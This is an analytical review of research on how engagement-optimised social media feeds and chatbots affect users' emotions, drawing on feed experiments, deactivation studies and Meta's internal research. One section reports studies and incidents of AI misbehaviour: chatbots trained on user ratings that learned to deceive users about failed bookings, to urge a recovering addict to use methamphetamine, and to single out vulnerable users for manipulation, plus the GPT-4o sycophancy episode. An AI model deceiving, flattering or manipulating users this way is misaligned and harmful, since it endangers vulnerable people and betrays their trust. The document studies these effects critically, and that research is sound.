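Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that software trained on people's behaviour will favour impulsive behaviour even if nobody wants it to. Quick, emotional responses are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. Companies also prefer data available in bulk. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on which videos people finished, rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys, because they had vastly more data on finished videos.

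This is an argument about incentives and statistics, and Lerman doesn't test it directly. Quick responses also aren't always bad. People laugh at a good joke without reflecting on it and are usually glad to have heard it.

It is also hard to show that a feed is exploiting people's impulses rather than giving them what they want. Milli and colleagues point out that someone may see emotional posts because they chose to follow emotional people. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one from the same accounts rules out that explanation, but users may still prefer the more emotional posts and have no way to ask for them. So researchers also need to ask people what they want to see and rely on those stated preferences.

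Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which researchers surveyed 715 users of X about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with the person's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people reply to posts that offend them, and the platform counts the replies as interest.

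That result fits the model well, but people may want to see posts that conflict with their values, for instance to know what their opponents are saying. Using the product can also change people's stated preferences. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, worry that long use could reshape a person's emotional responses until the new ones feel natural and the person no longer notices what they have stopped caring about. Surveys would then miss the harm too, and the claim would be very hard to test, because a satisfied user would be evidence neither for it nor against it.

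### How people who post learn what works

So far the pool of posts has stayed fixed. In practice people notice which of their posts do well and write more like them.

In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and retweets than usual when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again. The effect from one day to the next was small, but it can accumulate over months. A user whose outraged tweets got twice the usual feedback would be expected to express about 2% to 3% more outrage the following day.

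Something else, such as a scandal, might have made both the user and their followers angrier. So the researchers also ran experiments on a simulated social network, where they controlled the feedback, and participants there also learned to choose the outraged posts that earned more likes. Both parts of the study measured what people expressed, and a person can learn to write angrily without feeling any angrier.

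This learning would occur even without a ranking algorithm, since likes come from other people. In *Algorithm-Mediated Social Learning in Online Social Networks* (2023), Brady and colleagues explain what ranking may add. People pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral or emotional, or that comes from their own group. Brady and colleagues suggest that this tendency helped our ancestors to cooperate and to learn from those around them. Feeds built to hold attention show users more of this information than their acquaintances would normally produce, so users may conclude that other people are angrier than they really are. The paper is mainly theoretical. Milli and colleagues designed their audit partly because earlier studies had not separated the algorithm's effect from people's own choices.

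Professionals can respond much faster than ordinary users because they watch the numbers and their livelihoods depend on them. After Facebook's 2018 change, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of their successes was a list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain said that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works".

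As Hagey and Horwitz note, BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had a stake in any change that hurt its reach. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that wants to run a nasty campaign may be glad to blame the software. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the company's data scientists concluded that publishers and parties were shifting towards outrage.

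The feedback loop makes ranking's full effect harder to measure. Suppose a feed shows posts 0.35 SD angrier than the pool it draws from, and writers respond by making the whole pool 0.2 SD angrier. The feed is now 0.55 SD angrier than the original pool. An experiment comparing ranked and chronological feeds drawn from the new pool would still find a difference of only 0.35 SD, because both feeds contain the angrier posts. Such experiments can therefore understate ranking's effect. But researchers can't attribute the pool's whole rise in anger to ranking, since politics may have become angrier for other reasons. Facebook's spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

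### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A feed can only choose among posts that someone has written, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each person. Training it on users' feedback can therefore lead it to produce emotional responses that nobody at the company has seen.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and other Google researchers argue that current methods of training AI on users' immediate reactions count benefits such as comfort but miss slower harms. A user who feels comforted by a chatbot can give it a good rating immediately, but if the same user becomes less able to cope without it over the next year, no single rating will reflect that. The comfort may still be real, and the paper cites evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness and distress.

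In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how badly training on approval could go wrong. They further trained existing chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations included therapy-style talks, help with bookings, and political questions. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to give high ratings to harmful replies that pleased them.

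The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive. In the therapy setting, one encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week. In the booking setting, chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who believed it gave better ratings.

The most important result was that even when only 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests for flattery and harmful language often missed it. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

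However, the researchers deliberately included the vulnerable users and wrote them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot trained this way can learn to find such people if they exist, but not how many real people would give a good rating to a chatbot that urged them to take drugs. The models were also small, and commercial chatbots are trained on more than user approval.

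A milder version of the problem did reach the public. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company acknowledged that this behaviour, known as sycophancy, included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

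OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, it said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful alone, but together they had probably weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

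The checks before release had mostly gone well, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. This is OpenAI's own account, and it didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

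The episode is a clear example of an emotional by-product. OpenAI optimised the model for users' approval, not time spent, and the resulting model could make angry people angrier. Whether chatbots use emotion to prolong a conversation is a separate question, which researchers have studied mainly in companion apps.

### Wouldn't unhappy users leave?

One objection, made by an employee in a Facebook training video, is that people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them. On this view, a company that cares about next year's revenue should optimise long-term retention, meaning how many users it keeps, and the problem should correct itself.

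Platforms already test whether a change makes people return over the following days, so they can detect a feed that people enjoy for two hours and then feel bad about. Longer tests can overturn the results of short ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a company that ran only the short test would have annoyed its users and lost engagement.

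But the objection depends on people leaving when a product makes them worse off than they could be. The simplified model above shows why they might not. The user of the "more tempting" feed has a welfare of 11, far below the 35 that a better feed with the same viewing would provide, but still above zero, so quitting would make them worse off. Only the user of the "far more tempting" feed has a reason to leave. Competition would help if a rival offered the better feed, but people can't easily take their friends to another social network.

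Some harms also develop too slowly for A/B tests to detect. A person may realise after six months that an app has given them nothing lasting. By then the company has made many changes, and can't tell which one was responsible. Narayanan adds that A/B tests can't measure harms to society at all, since these affect the people in both groups. Someone who enjoys false stories about an election has no personal reason to stop reading them.

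Emotional harm can make people use a product more rather than leave it. A lonely person who uses a chatbot for company may see less of their friends, become lonelier and use the chatbot more. The developer's retention figures would then improve because the user was worse off. How often this happens is an open question, but developers can't tell from retention alone whether users stay because they are lonelier or because they are satisfied.

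At Facebook, users' interests sometimes conflicted with engagement, but not always. When the company stopped giving weight to angry reactions, activity didn't fall. But in the summer of 2018 many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse, while tests that August showed that the new ranking had mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. In early 2021 the company trained software to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". Strongly demoting those posts made people open the app less often, so Facebook demoted them less strongly.

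Because platforms have a commercial incentive to keep users and test their algorithms for retention, Milli and colleagues also predicted that Twitter's ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious than a chronological one. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the results didn't support. Twitter may have tested retention badly, or the feelings people reported after ten tweets may have little to do with whether they come back next month.

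In the GPT-4o incident, users in a sense forced a correction by complaining in public, after the update had done well on the company's own measurements. Subtler flattery might not have provoked such complaints.

### Feeds that model emotion to protect users

If a feed causes harm because it ignores emotion, one remedy is to make it take emotion into account. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, designed a system that does this. It normally recommends videos for engagement. When a user seems to have had three or more days in a row of negative or flat mood, it switches to a second program, trained on a reward with three parts:

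reward = engagement + α × emotional recovery + β × changes linked to recovery.

The recovery term is a bonus the program earns when the user's state changes from negative to neutral or positive. The last term rewards changes in behaviour that seem to improve mood, and α and β set the weights of these two terms.

In a 30-day simulation, 1,000 artificial users spent an average of 5.22 days in a negative state when the system recommended for engagement alone, and 2.14 days when engagement was not its only goal. The engagement reward fell by only 2.25%. If real people responded like this, companies could protect their users while losing very little engagement.

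There are strong reasons to doubt that the simulation's results would hold for real people. It contained only behaviour that the researchers had labelled as feelings. A day of much scrolling and little watching counted as "stressed", for example, and a burst of likes and shares as "excited". The program predicted these labels correctly 98.3% of the time, but the labels came from the same kind of behaviour it used as input. A real person may scroll quickly because they are bored or looking for a recipe, not because they are stressed.

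The emotional bonus also made little difference in the paper's own check. When Jain and colleagues removed it, the number of negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and users recovered slightly faster, in 7.74 days instead of 7.82. Both counts of negative days are far above the 2.14 in the main result, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Other proposals ask users what they want or value instead of guessing their moods. Lerman recommends that platforms survey people about what they want on reflection and combine the answers with measures of well-being. The team that studied X's feed built a browser extension that reorders posts according to values the user has stated. They acknowledge that it could show people only what they already agree with.

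Asking people about their moods is less intrusive than inferring them, but it only works if people take the time to answer. A system like Jain and colleagues' needs no effort from users, which also makes it risky. It keeps a running estimate of when each person is vulnerable and what tends to change their mood. A company could use the same estimate to find when someone is least able to put the phone down, just by dropping the bonus for recovery and keeping the one for engagement. Jain and colleagues warn of unintended emotional manipulation, and want any real version to require users' consent and give them control over it.

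## How much do social media feeds change what people feel?

A ranked feed may contain angrier posts without making its readers angrier. Someone can scroll past a stranger's rant about parking and feel nothing, or find it funny. To learn how feeds affect feelings, researchers have to change what people see, or pay them to stop using the feed, and then find out how they feel.

Experiments on this question have mostly found small average effects, which were clearest when researchers asked people about their feelings as they read. People are measurably angrier just after reading a hostile post. After weeks of using a different feed, they report much the same well-being as everyone else, although people who give up Facebook altogether become slightly happier.

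### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users to see whether moods spread between friends. The experiment covered 689,003 people who used the site in English. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University designed the study and reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

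Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, it had a 10% to 90% chance of omitting each post of the targeted type, depending on the user. Omitted posts stayed on the friend's own page, and private messages were unaffected. About 47% of posts contained a positive word and only 22% a negative one, so hiding positive posts removed more material. Each group therefore had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random.

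When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists usually call a small effect. Participants wrote about 200 words each during the week-long experiment, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people.

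Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that their effects were too small to matter, arguing that on a site as large as Facebook, even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about the total, but it doesn't show whether many people changed imperceptibly or a few changed a lot.

The study, best known for its claim about moods, also tested "whether posts with emotional content are more engaging", and the results on this question were clearer. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. If Facebook had wanted only to make people write more, this experiment would have given it a reason to show them positive posts. This does not fit easily with the common view that optimising for engagement always favours negative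 content, although writing status updates is only one kind of engagement.

### The dispute over consent

None of the participants had agreed to this particular experiment. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the experiment did not fall under its rules, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

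A month after the paper appeared in print, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that US rules for research on people usually call for informed consent and a chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow them. The journal stood by its decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with those principles.

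Companies routinely run A/B tests, so this one was unusual mainly for its subject and for being published. Facebook deliberately varied the emotional content of people's feeds to see whether their emotions would change to match. The paper stated that contagion makes people feel the same emotions "without their awareness", which made it harder to argue that a general data policy had prepared them for the experiment.

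### Why counting words is weak evidence of feeling

Kramer and colleagues inferred people's feelings from the same kind of word count they had used to choose which posts to hide, and did not ask anyone how they felt. The software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, checks each word against its lists without regard to the sentence around it, so it counts the "happy" in "I'm not happy" as a positive word.

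Mistakes like this don't necessarily favour either group, but they add noise that can hide a real difference, so friends' posts may affect emotional expression more than the study suggests. They also weaken the experiment itself, because some of the posts Facebook hid as "positive" were probably complaints.

A more serious problem is that people write for an audience. A woman whose feed is full of bad news may hold back her holiday photographs out of tact. If Facebook hides the bad news, she posts them with a cheerful caption, so she uses more positive words even though she was in a good mood all along. Tact would therefore also produce the increase in positive words that Kramer and colleagues found when negative posts were hidden, which they took as evidence that people weren't merely copying what they read.

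The analysis counted words in posts, so it covered only the roughly 620,000 participants who posted at least once that week. It missed anyone who became too miserable to post, or who cheered up and did something else instead.

The paper cites earlier research in which word counts correlated with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures. Those correlations make word counts a reasonable way to compare very gloomy writers with very cheerful ones, but they don't establish that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in mood. The experiment is good evidence that friends' posts affect what people write, but much weaker evidence that they affect how people feel.

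### Feelings while people read

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how much of each emotion the user felt on reading it.

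The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the chronological ones and made readers feel 0.27 SD angrier. The differences were larger for political tweets, at 0.75 SD for expressed anger and 0.37 SD for felt anger. Readers also felt slightly more sadness (0.09 SD), anxiety (0.12 SD) and happiness (0.12 SD).

Readers annoyed by a tweet may assume its author is angry, which would inflate the figure for expressed anger. Milli and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets too, and the results were similar. Readers' reports of their own feelings can't be checked this way.

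For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the chronological tweets (0.06 SD), but rated its political tweets lower (−0.18 SD). This bears on the argument that an angrier feed merely gives people what they want. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, the selection was less angry than the algorithm's and made readers feel happier. It was also less hostile, but mostly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, and it wasn't much less hostile to political opponents.

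The audit asked participants to rate four emotions after each tweet, which people don't normally do. They may forget most tweets within seconds and brood over one all evening. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm influenced even the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to ordinary use by changing people's feeds as they scrolled. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

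After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 of them a day to other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed was unaltered. Participants occasionally rated how angry or sad they felt, from 0 to 100, in short surveys that appeared among the posts.

When the extension demoted hostile posts, anger fell by 5.05 points (95% confidence interval 2.42 to 7.68) and sadness fell by 3.68. When it added hostile posts, anger rose by 5.13 points and sadness rose by 4.38. On this scale, 0 meant "none at all" and 25 meant "a little", so 5 points is a fifth of the distance between the two. Neither demoting nor adding hostile posts affected how calm or excited people felt.

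Removing and adding posts gave matching results, which makes it much more likely that the posts themselves caused the anger. Most participants were also unaware of the change, since 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X. But the survey appeared directly after an added hostile post, or where a demoted one would have been. The 5 points therefore measure how people felt at those moments, not their average mood during the day.

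The day after the experiment ended, people answered a separate survey about how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media that week. Their answers showed no significant effect. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that the changes in mood were probably short-lived. But the later survey was less sensitive, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. People answered it once, summarising a week on a five-point scale, whereas they had answered an average of 12 to 14 emotion surveys in their feeds during the experiment.

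Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effect on engagement, measured by visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They expect any effect to be small. But people who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, and the experiment couldn't distinguish even this doubling from chance. It therefore doesn't rule out a commercially important effect on reposts, though it does suggest that X could demote these posts for a week without losing many visits.

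### Changing the feed for weeks or months

Anger might do little harm if it fades within a few hours, or it might wear people down if it comes back every day. Longer experiments can help to distinguish these possibilities.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its ranked feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Three-quarters of the participants had already been using the ranked feed, so the study could separate the effect of switching the algorithm on from that of switching it off.

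Switching on X's algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, on an index based on people's answers about their use of X. Switching it off lowered engagement by about 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither change had a detectable effect on well-being or on affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the opposing party.

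Among people who switched to the ranked feed, well-being was 0.033 SD lower, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.10 SD lower to 0.04 SD higher. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with an effect larger than any average found in the big experiments on leaving social media. For people who switched the algorithm off, the interval is narrower, and any change in either direction was probably no more than about 0.05 SD.

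Another reason for caution about experiments that only turn an algorithm off is that its effects may persist. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the ranked feed moved people's political opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. The researchers think this is partly because people followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them and kept seeing those accounts' posts afterwards. If the same applied to feelings, people who returned to a chronological feed would still be reading posts from the accounts that upset them.

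Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried to improve feeds rather than just put them in date order. Their browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted posts showing compassion or curiosity and demoted insults and outrage, and another that added news from reliable sources.

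Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on well-being. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, so the changes did not cause severe commercial harm.

Kinder feeds could still make people happier, despite these results. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce political hostility and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, so they would have done little for someone made anxious by friends' holiday photographs. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ detectably from those who stayed.

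### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Researchers can also pay people to stay off a platform instead of changing its feed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the study with academics who had the final say over the analysis and the text. About a quarter of the users received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week.

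Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Allcott and colleagues combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. In both cases happiness changed most and anxiety least.

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The control groups' emotional state worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and leaving either platform offset more than half of a change that size. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times as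 much as leaving Facebook.

These figures measure the effect of leaving the whole product, not the effect of how its feed is ranked. Someone who leaves Facebook also loses birthday reminders, family photographs and arguments with former colleagues. Phone records from some of the participants showed that they spent about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and practically all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, and can't show what happens when people put down their phones.

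The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and everyone who enrolled was willing to leave the platform for $25 a week, so the study excluded people too attached to Instagram to accept that offer. Those users might feel much worse without the app at first, and perhaps much better later, if they depend on it for company.

### What the week off for the control group means

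The control group's week off makes the result harder to interpret. The experiment compared six weeks away with one, so it measured the effect of the additional five. Allcott and colleagues chose this design so that both groups would feel they were in a study about leaving social media, and neither would have a special reason to give the hoped-for answers.

If a week away does lasting good, the control group kept some of the benefit and the published figures understate the full effect. If a short break mainly makes people restless, the comparison leaves out some of the discomfort of quitting. Researchers disagree about which is more likely. *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, a blog post about earlier experiments, describes a re-analysis in which breaks shorter than a week seemed to make people feel worse and longer ones better. According to the post, such cut-offs are arbitrary.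 In a similar analysis with a two-week cut-off, leaving breaks of exactly two weeks out of the longer group roughly halved the effect.

The control group got their accounts back on 30 September, after a week off. The final survey began on 4 November and asked about the previous four weeks, so the week off could affect the answers only if its effects lasted into that period.

### Is the effect real, and does it matter?

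The statistical significance of the Instagram result depends on whether one corrects for the number of outcomes tested. Without correction, its p-value is 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the study measured 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. Allcott and colleagues had committed in advance to correcting for this, and the correction raised the Instagram figure to 0.14, above the threshold. The Facebook result was well below it, at 0.002. The correction is appropriate for someone looking for discoveries across the whole study, but it may be too strict for a reader interested only in mood, so the paper gives both figures.

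In *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, Nicastro (2025) reports the psychologist Christopher Ferguson's broader objection that effects below 0.21 SD can't be distinguished from statistical noise, and that people might begin to notice an effect only at about 0.41 SD. Ferguson also points out that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

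Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so it can't justify a fixed threshold of 0.21. In the Facebook experiment, which 17,802 people completed, it is about 0.03 SD either way. But a larger sample doesn't reduce bias in how people answer. People who have given up Facebook for six weeks may persuade themselves that it was worthwhile, and a modest bias of this kind could produce an effect of 0.06 SD. The control group's week off reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each person knew how long they had been away.

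Ferguson's threshold also has critics. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published by After Babel, argues that Ferguson's review of such experiments contains wrong effect sizes and sample sizes. The review had found no effect distinguishable from zero. The critique's authors have a stake in the dispute because they also defend the claims of *The Anxious Generation*, a book that blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health.

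Even an effect that is certainly real may be worth accepting for the benefits. Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?*, a post on an economics blog, suggests that Facebook and Instagram help people stay in touch and express opinions while causing "a very modest annoyance". That may describe the average user well, but it assumes that people can't have the benefits without the annoyance. A company might be able to remove some of the annoyance by ranking posts differently.

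### Meta's unpublished study

Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on another deactivation study in 2020, code-named "Project Mercury", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The study became public only through a lawsuit by US school districts. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

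The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the research and did not publish it. According to Carrier Management (2025), Meta decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Firstpost quotes an employee who disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face.

According to Fast Company, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was flawed because it had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a product influence how they feel without it. For example, someone who has read for years that Facebook causes misery may feel better after quitting because they expect to.

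Stone's objection is reasonable in principle, since the participants must have known that they had stopped using Facebook, and a week is a short time. But it is a reason to do a better study rather than abandon the subject. Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which Meta helped to run that same autumn, lasted longer, gave the control group a week off as well, and also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. The size of the effect can't be compared between the two studies because the published accounts of Project Mercury give no figures.

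The filing presents the case of people suing Meta and selects from the company's documents, so it is better evidence that some employees believed the result than that the result was correct.

### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | What changed | Participants | Effect on feelings | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Fewer positive or negative posts for a week | 689,003 Facebook users | Not asked; emotion words changed by 0.1 percentage points or less | 0.3% to 3.3% fewer words written |
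| Milli and colleagues | Ranked or chronological tweets, ten of each | 806 Twitter users | 0.27 SD more anger after ranked tweets | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts for a week | 1,256 X users | Anger 5 points lower or higher out of 100 while reading; no significant effect afterwards | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed on or off for seven weeks | 4,965 X users | No detectable effect on well-being | 0.14 SD more when switched on |
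| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings for up to six months | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | No detectable effect on well-being | Between 0.37 minutes less and 0.32 more per day |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Six weeks away instead of one | 19,857 | Emotional state 0.060 SD better | Does not apply |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Six weeks away instead of one | 15,585 | Emotional state 0.041 SD better | Does not apply |
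| Project Mercury | A week away from Facebook | Number not reported | Less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison; no sizes reported | Does not apply |

The effects of Twitter's algorithm (0.27 standard deviations) and Facebook (0.060) can't be ranked by size, so they don't show that Twitter's algorithm does more than four times as much emotional harm. Milli and colleagues' standard deviation describes how much people's reactions vary from tweet to tweet, while Allcott and colleagues' describes how much people differ in how they have felt for a month. A tweet can easily shift someone's reaction by a quarter of a standard deviation on the first measure without changing the second at all, just as a joke can make someone laugh without making them a more cheerful person.

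The estimates from the ranking experiments are uncertain enough to include an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook, so it is also too early to conclude that leaving a platform improves people's mood while changing its ranking does not. Nobody has yet run an experiment that compares people who leave a platform, people who use it with a gentler feed, and people who carry on as before, using the same questions for all three groups.

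### How a small average could hide large effects

The same average effect can come from very different mixes of individual effects. In each of the invented cases below, leaving an app improves emotional state by 0.06 SD on average.

| What happens to people who leave | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone feels very slightly better | 100% × 0.06 | 0.06 SD |
| One in twenty feels much better, the rest no different | 5% × 1.2 | 0.06 SD |
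| Some feel better, others worse | 16% × 0.75 − 12% × 0.5 | 0.06 SD |

In the first case, the app is a trivial nuisance. In the second, it seriously harms 5% of its users, who improve more than four times as much after leaving as people do with an average psychological treatment. In the third, it harms some users and comforts others, so forcing everyone to leave would hurt many of them.

The experiments so far provide only weak evidence about which case is closest to the truth. In Allcott and colleagues' study, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large. This fits the widespread worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook, by contrast, had larger effects on people over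 35. People who were already unhappy did not benefit detectably more than others from leaving either platform.

A subgroup average can also hide differences between individuals. If 0.111 SD is right for young women, nearly all of them could have improved slightly, or one in ten could have improved by more than a standard deviation. Age and sex may also be the wrong characteristics to look at. A feed might do the most damage to recently bereaved people or people with eating disorders, and an ordinary survey of adults includes few of them.

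### What would reveal effects on a few people

One method needs no new experiment. Researchers can compare the whole spread of answers in the two groups as well as the averages. Suppose that leaving an app improves 5% of people by 1.2 SD, and that these people are scattered randomly among the happy and the unhappy. The variance among those who leave would rise from 1 to

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.2² ≈ 1.07,

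so their standard deviation would be about 3% larger than the control group's. A study as large as Allcott and colleagues' might just detect that. If the 5% had instead been among the most unhappy to begin with, leaving would bring them closer to everyone else and the spread would shrink. In that case the bottom of the distribution should show the change, with fewer people saying that they felt depressed "all of the time".

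A better method is to test the same person repeatedly. An app could give each volunteer a gentler feed in some weeks and the usual one in others, in random order, and ask about their mood several times a day. After enough weeks, researchers could estimate how much the feed affects each person and check whether the same people react strongly each time. One bad week may be due to a cold, but if someone feels worse in nine of ten weeks with the usual feed and in only two of ten with the gentler one, the feed has probably affected them. The method works badly if the effects take months to develop or wear off.

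Researchers would have to study severe harm directly. If a feed caused serious depression in one user in 10,000, a survey of 20,000 users would include about two of them. To find such harm, researchers would need to randomly change the feeds of millions of people and link the changes to medical records. This would require the platforms' cooperation and much better consent than Facebook obtained in 2012.

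Even if we knew exactly how each individual reacts, we would miss harm that depends on everyone using the same app. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains that most experiments measure what happens when one person quits while their friends carry on. A teenager who leaves Instagram by herself may stop comparing herself with models, but she may also miss a party her classmates arranged there. If the gain and the loss cancel out, the experiment shows no effect. If the whole class had left, they would have arranged the party some other way.

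Other people's social media use can also affect someone who has never had an account, as when friends show her posts on their phones or become gloomier company. The experiment's control group and its quitters both live with these effects, so comparing the two groups can't detect them. Felton adds that quitting may not undo the effects of joining. A boy who has spent two years comparing himself with influencers may keep the habit through three weeks without them.

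Felton argues only that small results from individual quitters are poor evidence against the larger effects, not that those effects exist. Researchers could test for them by assigning whole schools or groups of friends to give up an app, or to delay joining it. They would then compare these groups with similar ones, counting every member, even those who never used the app.

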